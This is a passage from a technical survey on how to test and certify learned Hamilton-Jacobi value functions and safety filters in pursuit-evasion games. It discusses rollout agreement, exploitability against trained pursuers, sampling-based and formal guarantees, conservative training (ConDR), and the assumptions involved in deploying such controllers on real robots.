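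The grid policy is also no longer the true standard in these trials, because it is meant to be optimal for a three-second chase, and a state that is safe for three seconds may be lost over 500 seconds on a floor with edges. The results show which policy works better on this floor, but not how far either is from optimal play. In three-minute flights with two small drones, the following rule raised the share of time the pursuer held the evader in its capture zone from 11.6% to 26.4%, but nobody has computed a true value for that game either.

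### Agreement between a network and its own policies

When there is no reference solution, experimenters often check a learned value function against rollouts of the policies derived from it. Li and colleagues did this for games that combine 5 or 25 of their energy-limited chases and so have 10 or 50 state variables. They drew 2,048 random starts for each game and used the learned value function to control both sides. Of the starts predicted to be safe, 99.1% ended without a loss in 10 dimensions and 96.4% in 50. Of those predicted to be lost, 94.7% and 85.4%, respectively, ended in a loss.

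These figures measure how consistent V̂ is with the payoff of one pair of policies, and that payoff may differ from both V and V_π. For example, in the line game with the slower evader, a network might give the value 1 to every gap above one metre. The function is flat there, so it gives neither player a direction. If both stand still, no run from such a gap ends in capture, so the rollouts always agree with the network. But with four seconds left, the pursuer can force capture from every gap up to 5 metres.

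Real networks are rarely that bad, but they can have a milder version of this fault. The slopes of one function determine both the prediction and the pursuer's steering. If the function is wrong about some way of attacking, the pursuer may never try it, and the rollouts will not show the error. Low agreement between the prediction and the rollouts shows that something is wrong, and high agreement rules out many training mistakes. But checking agreement cannot replace a comparison with the true value or a test against a strong independent opponent.

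When the network's prediction and a rollout disagree, the cause is also uncertain. If the network labels a starting state safe but the evader is caught, the evader's policy has certainly failed there, but a better evader may still be able to escape. If the network labels a starting state lost but the evader escapes, the pursuer may have failed to make a capture that was possible.

A rollout proves more when there is no opponent, because one successful run shows that success was possible from its starting state. Feng and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a narrow gate, a task with no opponent. About 20% of the successful runs began in states that their learned value function had classified as unsafe. Unless the simulation was wrong, all of these are false-unsafe errors. In a pursuit game, escaping one pursuer doesn't prove that the starting state is safe against every pursuer.

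Li and colleagues used rollouts because a grid in 10 or 50 dimensions is out of the question, but their game has a cheaper reference. The motion of each pair depends only on its own two players, and the evaders lose when the smallest margin among the pairs reaches zero. The evader in every pair can guarantee the value of its own chase. The pursuer in the worst pair can hold the margin down to the value of that chase. The value of the whole game is therefore

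$$V(\tau,x)=\min_i V_i(\tau,x_i)$$

where V_i is the value of pair i alone. Twenty-five grids of 100 by 100 points, with 250,000 values in total, would be enough to check the 50-dimensional network at any state. The network would still have had to learn a function of 50 variables, so the test would not be trivial, although it would say little about games in which the pairs interact.

Feng and colleagues used this kind of structure to test a network on a system with 80 state variables and no opponent. The network's mean squared error against the true value was 0.023, compared with 5.9 for ISAACS. Li and colleagues made a similar reduction for their two cars with steering-dependent speed. They trained the network on all six coordinates and compared slices of its tube with a grid solution in three relative coordinates. The slices matched closely, though the network classified slightly too many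 states as lost.

Near the boundary, even a good value and a good policy will often disagree, so it helps to report those states separately. In another test, Li and colleagues flew a simulated drone to a target in adverse wind. The learned value predicted success from 922 starts, and the drone reached the target in 837 of them. Of the 97 starts with learned values within 0.05 of zero, 51 failed, compared with 34 of the other 825. Those 34 are the more serious errors, because the value had predicted success by a wider margin.

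### A new pursuer for a frozen evader

The strongest practical test of a policy is to freeze it and train a new opponent for the sole purpose of beating it, which leaves the pursuer with a one-player problem. Game theorists call the ideal result a best response. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, define the exploitability of a policy as the gap between the value of the game and the policy's worst-case payoff. For an evader this is

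$$V(\tau,x)-V_\pi(\tau,x)$$

If the true value at a starting state is 0.05 metres and the best response reduces the margin to −0.10 metres, the exploitability there is 0.15 metres.

An optimal strategy is not always the best response to a flawed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player chooses at random and only breaks even on average against someone who always shows rock, while a player who has noticed the habit wins every round. In a chase, many of the pursuer's actions may be equally good against a perfect evader, especially where V equals ℓ. A pursuer that follows the true value can choose any of them and may miss the one that would lead to a flawed evader's capture. Another pursuer might therefore capture the ISAACS evader more than the 60 times that the grid pursuer did.

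Pursuit games on street maps show the same limit. The players move from junction to junction, and a program can work backwards from the captures to compute how many steps the pursuers need from every combination of positions. With two pursuers and 100 junctions, there are a million combinations. In *R2PS*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that an evader using these results is optimal if it sees the pursuers' move before choosing its own, and they train and test learned pursuers against it. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the algorithm, describes doing well against such an opponent as a necessary condition for a robust policy, though it isn't a sufficient one.

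Testing against a fixed collection of opponents has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues tested their method in a game between two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long. A robot wins by reaching the far line first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They estimated each policy's exploitability by playing it against a pool of policies from nine training methods and taking the strongest opponent's wins minus losses, as a share of all games. Exploitability was 0.11 for their own method and 0.54 to 0.75 for the others. This is good evidence that their policy is harder to beat than the others, but none of the opponents had trained specifically to beat it. A new attacker might do much better, as new attackers did against the hardened Go programs.

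The effect can be large in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents for the fighting game Street Fighter and trained a new opponent against each until the opponent's results stopped improving. Against an agent from a method in which two players learn independently, the new opponent won 96% of the time with the agent on one side of the screen and 91% with it on the other.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles and uses a version of the test that needs less computation. At every decision, the opponent receives the agent's current strategy and picks the best reply to it under a fixed evaluation. One agent, which used a common form of tree search, broke even against fixed opponents but lost ground to this informed opponent in every mode of play, a weakness that a tournament alone would not have revealed.

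A trained opponent may miss the best attack. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained new opponents against frozen versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Against more experienced versions, the opponents' average gain fell to about 0.25 units per round. The paper calls this a lower bound, because a better opponent might find more to exploit. Similarly, if a trained pursuer captures an evader from a start that is truly safe, the evader must have made a mistake, but if the pursuer fails, another might still succeed.

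Training many opponents makes a test less likely to miss a successful attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained 432 attackers with different settings and found that settings that worked against one defence often failed against others. It therefore tested each agent against more than 2,000 attackers of three types. It recommends reporting either the agent's lowest score or its average score against a chosen share of the strongest attackers, such as the strongest 5%. For an evader, a tester can apply a stricter measure and count a starting state as a loss if any of the pursuers wins from it.

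The game of two identical cars allows an even better test, because the best response can be computed on a grid instead of learned. If the frozen evader's steering depends only on the pursuer's relative position and heading, the remaining one-player problem has three state variables, so a grid with 100 points for each needs only a million cells. The backward recursion then fixes the evader's action at π(x), minimizes over the pursuer's actions alone, and gives V_π for every state. Subtracting V_π from the value that Merz's barriers provide gives the exploitability at every start, including those that no trained pursuer would have found.

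This calculation also has errors. A bang-bang policy can reverse its steering between neighbouring grid points, so the recursion should use the policy's real update interval, and the tester should repeat it on a finer grid. The calculation is much harder for a network trained on all six coordinates, because the network may steer differently in different parts of the floor even when the relative position is the same. Computing an exact best response to such a network would again require a six-dimensional grid.

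## Turning a learned value function into a guarantee

If a trained pursuer fails to catch an evader, another pursuer might still succeed. A guarantee has to rule this out for a stated set of states and range of opponents. Several methods try to provide such a guarantee for a learned value function, and they differ in how much they cover.

| Method | States covered | Opponents covered |
|---|---|---|
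| Simulate random starts | All but a small share, with high confidence | At most the one in the simulation |
| Fit a statistical model of the errors | None with certainty | The one in the simulation |
| Bound how far nearby runs can drift apart | Every state in a small ball | All within the assumed limits |
| Prove that safe states lead only to safe states | Every state in a region | None in the 2024 version |
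| Prove a limit on the equation error | Every state in a region | All within the assumed limits |
| Train the value to err on the safe side | Every state, but only for an ideal solution | All within the assumed limits |

All these guarantees are about a model of the game, so they apply to a real robot only as far as the model's equations and input limits describe that robot.

### Random starts and a raised threshold

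*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) starts with a learned value function V̂ and the policy that follows its gradient. The program draws N random starts, simulates the policy from each, and finds the failed start with the highest learned value. That value becomes a threshold, and only states above it count as safe. The program repeats this with N new starts above the threshold until a whole batch succeeds.

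In one example, a car has to avoid a fixed circle with a radius of 0.25 metres. Lin and Bansal stopped DeepReach's training after 8,000 iterations instead of the usual 100,000, to see whether the procedure would still work with a poor value function. The procedure finished in four rounds with a threshold of 0.37 metres. The correction was large because the worst failure sets the threshold for the whole state space.

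The number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose that more than a share ε of the states above the threshold lead to failure. Each random start then succeeds with a probability below 1 − ε, so the chance that all N succeed is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this chance below β, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives 2,292 runs without a failure. The tester can then say with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that the policy fails from at most 1% of the states above the threshold. Lowering β to 10⁻²⁰ only doubles the number of runs, but lowering ε to 0.1% takes ten times as many. The 2022 paper uses a looser formula that would require 4,806 runs. Each new threshold adds another chance of passing by luck, but over four rounds this raises the risk to at most 4β, which is still negligible.

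A single failure spoils a batch, however, and learned values nearly always have a few bad spots. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. With k failures in N runs, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when k = 0. They tried this on three cars that have to avoid each other. Loosening the limit on the failing share from 0.001% to 0.026% raised the certified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

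They also retrained the network to predict how runs under its own policy would end, since the certificate depends on those outcomes. In one task, a rocket has to land without entering no-go zones. No threshold on the original network's value met a failure limit of 0.01%, but the retrained network gave a certified volume of 0.19.

### What a clean sample can miss

If the starts are uniformly random, "at most 1%" refers to a share of the volume of possible starting states, and a region with a small share can still be wide when there are many state variables. In six dimensions, a cube that fills 1% of a box has sides 46% as long as the box's. A policy could fail everywhere in such a cube and still pass, but a robot that often starts there would fail far more than 1% of the time.

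*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a similar point about conformal prediction, a statistical method that leads to the same formula as above. A set built this way may contain most sampled end states but miss a rare, separate part of what the system can reach. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, calculate how much a sampling guarantee weakens when the distribution of runs shifts by a limited amount. This calculation helps if conditions change gradually, but a pursuer that looks for weak spots may shift the distribution much further.

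One step in the proof also fails when there is an opponent. Lin and Bansal's models have only one player, so the share of lost states cannot exceed the share of failed runs. With a pursuer in the simulation, it can exceed that share, because the evader may start in a lost state and still survive that particular pursuer. In the TurtleBot game, MADR's evader lost 17 times to the grid pursuer but only once to the DeepReach pursuer. Millions of runs against the DeepReach pursuer would measure the evader's success rate against it very precisely but would not reveal the losses to the grid pursuer. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

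*From Global to Local* (2026) describes a check that a robot can repeat while it moves. A program takes the opponent's current state and simulates 30 steps from each of 468 possible robot positions, spaced 10 centimetres apart. This concentrates the samples on the current situation, but the result still depends on how the simulated opponent moves.

### A statistical model of the errors

A tester can estimate the error separately at each state instead of shifting one threshold everywhere. Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022), in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, tried this on a pursuit game between two identical cars, which they had solved on a coarse grid with points 0.1 apart. At one state, the computed value was 0.025, which indicated that the evader was safe. But when both cars followed the computed solution, the pursuer caught the evader with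 a margin of −0.01. The paper concludes that the evader could not have escaped from that state, but the run shows only that the evader failed to escape when it followed the computed solution.

Vertovec and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the differences between predicted and simulated margins at 1,000 random states and times. A Gaussian process predicts the error at a new state from the errors at similar states, and gives a standard deviation that grows with distance from the samples. Correcting the value with the predicted error and recomputing the policies cut the typical difference between prediction and outcome from 0.048 to 0.016. The error model still worked after small changes in the cars' speeds, but doubling both speeds made it unreliable.

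A safety filter can use the standard deviation to take over from the ordinary controller wherever the prediction is uncertain. (The rule printed in the paper has its inequality reversed, which would leave the ordinary controller in charge there.) But the standard deviation does not provide a guarantee. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect the errors to follow a normal distribution, and all the recorded outcomes come from one pursuer playing one evader.

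### Every disturbance, near one tested run

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) obtains a guarantee against every permitted disturbance by bounding how far two runs can drift apart. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. Let Lₓ and L_d be the Lipschitz constants of one time step of the motion with respect to the state and the disturbance, respectively.

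The program simulates one run without disturbances and records the controls. Another run uses the same controls, but starts up to εₓ away and faces disturbances of size up to ε_d at every step. After t steps, the distance between the two runs is at most

$$\Delta_t = L_x^{\,t}\,\varepsilon_x + L_d\,\varepsilon_d\,\big(1+L_x+\dots+L_x^{\,t-1}\big)$$

If the simulated run always keeps a margin larger than Δₜ, no run that starts in the ball of radius εₓ can fail. A similar check shows that all these runs reach the target. But Δₜ can grow exponentially. With Lₓ = 1.1, εₓ = 0.1 and L_dε_d = 0.01, it is 0.74 after 15 steps and 3.4 after 30. A second version solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the worst state in a tighter set, which takes longer but can certify more states. Both versions run about ten times per second.

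In the main test, a small drone has to overtake another and fly through a gate. It can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis, while the other drone's acceleration can differ from its predicted value by up to 0.1. In simulations with random disturbances, the drone succeeded from 88.9% of the starts in the learned safe set and from every start in the certified set. With real drones, it succeeded from all 50 certified starts, not counting a few crashes that the experimenters attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking failures, neither of which the certificate covers.

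This method fixes the drone's controls in advance, which works here because the other drone is mostly predictable. Against an equally agile pursuer, an evader that cannot react would need a lot of room, so the method would certify few starting states near the boundary of the tube.

### Proofs that cover a whole region

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do not require the learned value to be accurate. For every state x and the next state x′ under the policy, they check two conditions, which in the signs used here are

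$$\hat V(x)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ \ell(x)\ge0,\qquad \hat V(x)\ge0\ \Rightarrow\ \hat V(x')\ge0$$

The conditions allow a constraint value of exactly zero. Together, they mean that a run from a state labelled safe never leaves the safe set or violates the constraint.

Their networks are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear programming solver can search every piece for a violation of the conditions. If it proves there is none, the conditions hold at every state in the region. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that state to the training data. Retraining on such states tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes to nothing, so Yang and colleagues add a loss term to counteract this.

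One study verified value functions for nine control tasks, but checking even a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. The method also requires piecewise linear dynamics, and the tasks have no opponent. A solver could treat an opponent's input as another unknown in the search, but that would make the problem larger.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, verify the differential equation itself, in a form that includes an opponent. Suppose that V̂ differs from ℓ by at most ε₁ when no time is left, and that the equation error is at most ε₂ in size at every state and time. Then

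$$|\hat V(\tau,x)-V(\tau,x)|\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\tau$$

A solver for nonlinear formulas searches for a state that breaks either limit. The demonstration used a one-player problem with two state variables and a network with a single layer of 16 neurons. The solver proved a total error limit of 0.30 in 23 minutes. It then tried a limit of 0.27 and found a violation in 22 seconds, but after the network was retrained, it proved that limit in 46 minutes. It went on to prove a limit of 0.243 in 92 minutes, and an attempt to lower the limit further failed. The function that defines the starting set has a minimum of −0.5, so an error of 0.243 leaves a wide band of undecided states.

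Another kind of verifier sends a whole box of states through a network at once and calculates limits on the output, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. These limits are valid but can be too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two terms of x − x separately calculates limits of −1 and 1, even though the answer is always 0. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the limits but takes more computation.

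Adams, Cullen and Alpcan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games*, use a verifier of this kind that can also handle derivatives. From its limits they calculate each player's regret, which is the most that the player could gain by changing only its own policy. Over a game of length T, the regret is at most

$$T\,(2\delta_1+\delta_3+2\nu M)+2\delta_2$$

Here δ₁ bounds the equation error, δ₂ bounds the error at the end of the game, and δ₃ bounds how far each action falls short of the best one. The term νM comes from the diffusion that smooths the equation. If δ₁ is 0.01 and the other terms are zero, no player can gain more than 0.02 in a one-second game. The formula covers the policies as well as the value, but only for games whose costs add up over time and include a quadratic cost for control effort. It therefore does not cover a smallest-margin payoff with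 bang-bang steering.

### Training the value to err on the safe side

A two-sided error limit treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although only an overestimate can make a lost state look safe. Givens and colleagues therefore developed ConDR (Conservative DeepReach), which trains the learned value to stay below the true value. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) takes a similar approach.

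ConDR relies on the fact that a function can be a safe underestimate without solving the equation. Let e be the differential branch for a smooth candidate V̂:

$$e=\frac{\partial\hat V}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla\hat V)$$

Suppose e ≤ 0 and V̂ ≤ ℓ everywhere, and the evader starts where V̂ = 0.3. If the evader steers by the gradient of V̂, V̂ cannot fall during the chase, whatever the pursuer does, for the same reason that a safety filter works. The margin is never below V̂, so it stays at 0.3 or more. The evader can therefore guarantee a margin of 0.3, so the true value at the start is at least 0.3. Such a V̂ is a subsolution, and the comparison principle gives the same result.

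ConDR satisfies V̂ ≤ ℓ through the form of its output:

$$\hat V(\tau,x)=\ell(x)-\tau\,\ln\!\big(1+\exp N(\tau,x)\big)$$

where N is the output of the network. The logarithm is always positive, so V̂ equals ℓ when no time is left and lies below it at all other times.

No such formula ensures that e ≤ 0, so training has to push e down. The main part of the loss is

$$\max(0,\ e+\varepsilon)$$

with a safety margin ε of 0.02 in the two-car game. An error of e = −0.05 costs nothing, while e = 0.01 costs 0.03. DeepReach would penalise both in a state where the differential branch should be zero. Because ConDR aims for −ε instead of zero, a training error smaller than ε still leaves e negative.

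On its own, this loss allows a useless answer. In the line game with the slower evader, take V̂ = |r| − 1 − 10τ. Its equation error is e = −10 + 1 = −9, so the loss is zero. But with a gap of 5 metres and one second left, this function gives −6, while the true value is 3. ConDR therefore adds a second term,

$$\min\big(|e+\varepsilon|,\ \ell-\hat V\big)$$

which is zero only if V̂ equals ℓ or e equals −ε. For the useless function it is 8.98 in that state. A third term, with a small weight, penalises values of e below −ε.

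If all these losses were zero everywhere, V̂ would be the exact solution V_ε of an equation shifted by ε. Givens and colleagues prove that

$$V(\tau,x)-\varepsilon\tau\ \le\ V_\varepsilon(\tau,x)\ \le\ V(\tau,x)$$

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original equation. The lower bound comes from comparing V_ε with V − ετ, which has the same slopes in the state as V but a slope in τ that is lower by ε. This makes V − ετ a subsolution of the shifted equation, so it cannot lie above the solution V_ε. In the line game, V_ε is |r| − 1 − (1 + ε)τ for wide gaps, which is lower than the true value by the full ετ. In the two-car game, with ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, the difference is at most 2 centimetres, and the capture radius is 25 centimetres.

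### ConDR in the two-car game

Givens and colleagues trained each method five times and compared the results with a solution computed on a grid with 81 points per coordinate. They also used each learned value as a safety filter for a car that otherwise drives straight ahead. For each training run, they tested the filter from 400 starts that were safe according to the grid solution. The simple pursuer always turns towards the evader as fast as it can, while the learned pursuer follows a fixed DeepReach value.

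| | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the lost sets | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| Lost states called safe | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
| Safe states called lost | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% |
| Collision rate, simple pursuer | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Collision rate, learned pursuer | 0.040 | 0.172 | 0.004 |
| Share of steps overridden, simple pursuer | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Share of steps overridden, learned pursuer | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

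Without a filter, the collision rates were 0.178 and 0.215. ConDR had the lowest overlap but by far the fewest collisions, which is possible because overlap counts both kinds of error equally. MADR misclassified about 30 times as many lost states as safe, an error that makes a filter take over too late. ConDR prevented these collisions with almost no extra interventions. A combination of ConDR and MADR had the highest overlap, 0.963, but its collision rates were 0.077 and 0.153.

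The pursuer in this comparison followed DeepReach, and one that followed the grid solution would have been a harder test. All the networks trained for only 15,000 iterations, compared with 110,000 for the original DeepReach network. MADR made almost no false-safe errors in the TurtleBot game, so its poor result here may partly reflect the training settings.

In the six-coordinate version of the game, ConDR's value was at or below the true value in 99.4% of states. Its collision rates from safe starts were still 0.021 and 0.078, compared with 0.034 and 0.098 for DeepReach. A perfect evader would escape from all of these starts, so the collisions come from late overrides or poor steering. The filter takes over only when V̂ reaches zero, so its only safety margin is the small gap between V̂ and the true value.

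Raising the threshold can also make DeepReach's filter more cautious. In the three-coordinate game, DeepReach and MADR needed thresholds of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions, and then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did at a threshold of zero. Givens and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds so that each method misclassified at most 1% of lost states as safe. ConDR's lost set then filled 8.82% of the state space and DeepReach's filled 9.00%, while the true figure was 8.63%. With six coordinates, the figures were 7.63% for ConDR and 7.60% for DeepReach, so ConDR had no advantage in volume.

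Two larger tests had no opponent and used starting states from which a collision might already have been unavoidable. With three cooperating vehicles, the collision rate was 0.042 for ConDR and 0.126 for DeepReach. For a drone with 13 state variables, the rate was 0.052 for ConDR and 0.081 for DeepReach, but ConDR intervened on 1.4% of steps and DeepReach on 0.6%.

### A value that calls every state lost

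Givens and colleagues also trained versions of ConDR with parts of the loss removed. One version kept the output formula and the one-sided loss, but had no safety margin and no term to prevent the useless answer that every state is lost. This version called every state lost, so it made no false-safe errors, its value was never above the true one, and it violated neither condition at any sampled state. As a filter, it had a collision rate of 0.348 against the simple pursuer, about twice the rate with no filter. The filter was always on, but following the gradient of a very low value guarantees only a very low margin. A safety certificate is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports how many states it labels safe.

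The output formula alone accounts for much of ConDR's improvement. Adding it to DeepReach cut the collision rate from 0.046 to 0.019 and raised the overlap to 0.963. Removing it from the full method raised the collision rate from zero to 0.090. The safety margin mainly affects the equation. Raising ε from 0 to 0.02 cut the share of sampled states where the full method violated a condition from 25.6% to 1.2%.

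### When the cars differ from the model

The safety margin can also compensate for errors in the model. Suppose e ≤ −ε everywhere under the modelled dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε. Then e ≤ 0 under the true dynamics, so V̂ still lies below the true value.

To test this, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, without changing the filter's model. They trained versions with ε = 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each version's collision rate stayed about the same until M roughly equaled ε, and then rose. The version with ε = 0 failed almost as early as DeepReach. Larger margins also reduced overlap, roughly in proportion to ε.

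The theorem does not quite explain why the limit should be M = ε. If both cars normally drive at 0.75 metres per second, as in other versions of this benchmark, a pursuer directly behind the evader gains 1.5M metres per second. Where the value changes by one metre per metre of distance, the theorem therefore covers M only up to about two thirds of ε. The limit in the experiments was somewhat higher, possibly because the pursuers did not fully exploit the mismatch.

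### Why the theorem does not cover the trained network

The bound ετ applies to V_ε, the exact solution of the shifted equation. A trained network only approximates V_ε, because training reduces the loss at sampled points and never brings it to zero everywhere. In the three-coordinate game, ConDR's value exceeded the true value in about 4% of states.

Givens and colleagues also prove a bound that does apply to a trained network. If e is at most δ everywhere, V̂ exceeds the true value by at most δτ, so raising the threshold by δ times the horizon restores the guarantee. They estimated δ from 200,000 random states and times, using the same kind of statistics as Lin and Bansal. For the three-coordinate game, the estimate was 0.004, so the threshold would rise by less than half a centimetre. But the estimate holds for only 99% of the sampled region, with 99.9% confidence, and the theorem requires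 it to hold at every state. A pursuer may be able to steer the chase into the remaining 1%, where the estimate does not limit the error.

A verifier could close this gap by proving that e ≤ 0 at every state and time. This requires only an upper bound, whereas Solanki and colleagues have to bound the equation error from above and below. The obstacle is the size of ConDR's networks, which have three layers of 512 neurons each. In Solanki and colleagues' demonstration, the solver took an hour and a half to prove its best bound for a network with one layer of 16 neurons.

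## What a result in the game says about a controller in use

Suppose a learned evader passes every test in the game. Its value matches the true one, no pursuer can catch it from a safe start, and a verifier has proved this for every state in the region. These results are about a set of equations, so an engineer needs several more assumptions to conclude that a robot with the same policy will avoid collisions in a warehouse.

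| Premise | Evidence | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent in the game is at least as bad as anything the robot will meet | Measurements can supply bounds on speed and turning | Nobody ever exceeds the bounds |
| The robot knows the true state | Simulations in which an ordinary filter fails without it | The robot judges its own uncertainty correctly |
| The equations describe the real motion | Trials with real cars, but no reference solution | Errors stay within the disturbance that the model allows |
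| Accuracy in a small game predicts accuracy in a large one | Mixed, with clear counterexamples | The large problem is hard in the same ways |
| A set of states covers every failure that matters | True of collisions, almost by definition | No serious harm lies outside the set |

### Opponents who are not trying to win

A worst-case guarantee also covers weaker opponents. If V_π is positive, the evader survives every permitted input, including a distracted driver's steering. The premise about the opponent therefore fails only if someone acts outside the bounds. Widening the bounds guards against that but leaves fewer safe states, and a controller that treats everyone as a pursuer may hardly move. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) objects to zero-sum models on these grounds, since most people a robot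 meets in civilian life are not trying to hit it.

Guarding against the worst case can often keep a controller from finishing its task. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, simulates a car that meets a person crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is walking, at up to 2 metres per second in either direction across the road, or riding a Segway at up to 8. A filter trained for the worst case has to allow for both possibilities throughout. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause trouble, the filter kept the car safe in 77.7% and let it finish within ten seconds in only 37.6%.

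A second filter kept a probability for each hypothesis and updated it from the person's observed movements. It ignored actions that belonged only to hypotheses whose probability had fallen below a threshold. It kept the car safe in 94.3% of trials, and 99.8% of trials finished in time.

The more cautious filter was also less safe. An exact worst-case filter never loses from a state it classifies as safe, so the failures must come from errors in the learned value or from starts outside the safe set. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the drawbacks of assuming the worst case from the difficulty of learning the worst-case solution.

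Narrowing the bounds during the encounter also gives the opponent a new weakness to exploit, the car's inference. The trained opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's beliefs close to even. In a further 20,000 trials with a stricter safety threshold, the inferred bounds failed to include the opponent's real action in 475, and 338 of those trials (71%) ended in failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%). Hu also notes that a certificate from such trials covers only the simulated opponent.

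### Games with partly shared aims

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a general-sum game, in which each player has its own payoff and one player's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, two drivers who reach a crossing together both want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Suppose going first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0, and a crash costs each of them 100. If one goes, the other does best to wait. The two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver could gain by changing only their own choice. Each driver gets 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other.

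This makes a general-sum game a poor benchmark. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so a tester can compare a controller's result with one number. The crossing game has no such number until someone decides which equilibrium the drivers will follow. In the zero-sum version, the other driver wants a crash regardless of the consequences, so the best choice is to wait.

The theory is also less complete. Zhang and colleagues say nobody has proved that a general-sum game in continuous time has a value when the players don't know each other's aims and must respect constraints such as avoiding collisions. They therefore study games in which both players know both payoffs.

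A tester would also have to decide who reacts to whom. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) examines recorded traffic and finds vehicles that act at the same time, vehicles that act in turn, and pairs in which one consistently leads, so no single game fits them all. The worst-case game needs less information because it depends on what other drivers can do, not on what they want.

### Bounds, filters and the cost of caution

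Engineers who keep the worst-case game can still make it less cautious by choosing tighter bounds on the disturbance. Training does not determine these bounds. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), for example, a program learns the most harmful disturbance, but only from a set the designer prescribes.

Designers can also use the value only as a safety filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the best policy under a perfect filter gets as much long-run reward as the best policy that never leaves the largest safe set. A perfect filter replaces an action with a safe one if and only if the original action could take the state out of that set. The available policies are therefore exactly the safe ones. The proof assumes that such a filter exists, that training starts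 inside the safe set, and that the environment doesn't change over time.

In one set of experiments, a simulated vehicle had two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square of walls. One filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the vehicle could still stop after taking it. This filter prevented every violation in five training runs on each task, and the finished policies did at least as well as those trained without a filter. A filter that relied only on a learned value allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

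The theorem compares policies that share the same safe set. If the other driver's top speed in the model is twice the real one, the safe set is too small, and even the best policy inside it may perform poorly. Oh and colleagues therefore answer the complaint that filters waste performance, but not the complaint that the modeled opponent is unrealistic. Their test tasks also had no opponent.

How often a filter intervenes depends heavily on who or what is driving, and a filter seldom intervenes if the controller seldom goes near the boundary. ConDR's filter overrode 5% to 7% of steps in the two-car game, where the task controller drove straight ahead. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a different kind of filter changed 8.45% of an operator's commands in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in another. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability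 for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues put a reachability filter in a full-size car and asked a professional driver to push towards the edge of the track. The filter changed 84.1% of the commands, including 99% of those near the edge and 15% of those far from it.

How a filter intervenes also matters, at least to people. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), drivers tried a racing assistant that changed their commands smoothly and as little as possible. They felt more in control and more comfortable with it than with a conventional filter, and they were more satisfied.

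### The two-car game with noisy position estimates

The game assumes that both players see the exact state, but a robot has only its sensor readings. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so it can't be safe if a shelf hides everything beyond 1.5 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists sensing range among the factors that determine whether a robot can stay safe. In one of Derajić's designs, a network learns only how much to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle, so a network error can never place a detected obstacle inside the safe set, but an undetected one is still a danger.

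In November 2026 Paudel and Borquez measured what noise does to a filter in the two-car game. They used the speeds and the 25-centimetre capture radius from Wang and Wu's version, but let the evader turn at up to 4 radians per second instead of 3. The evader knows the relative heading but has to estimate the pursuer's relative position with an extended Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with the equations of motion and tracks the uncertainty. The noise is deliberately large, and the standard deviation of the estimate settles at about 22 centimetres in each direction, almost the capture radius.

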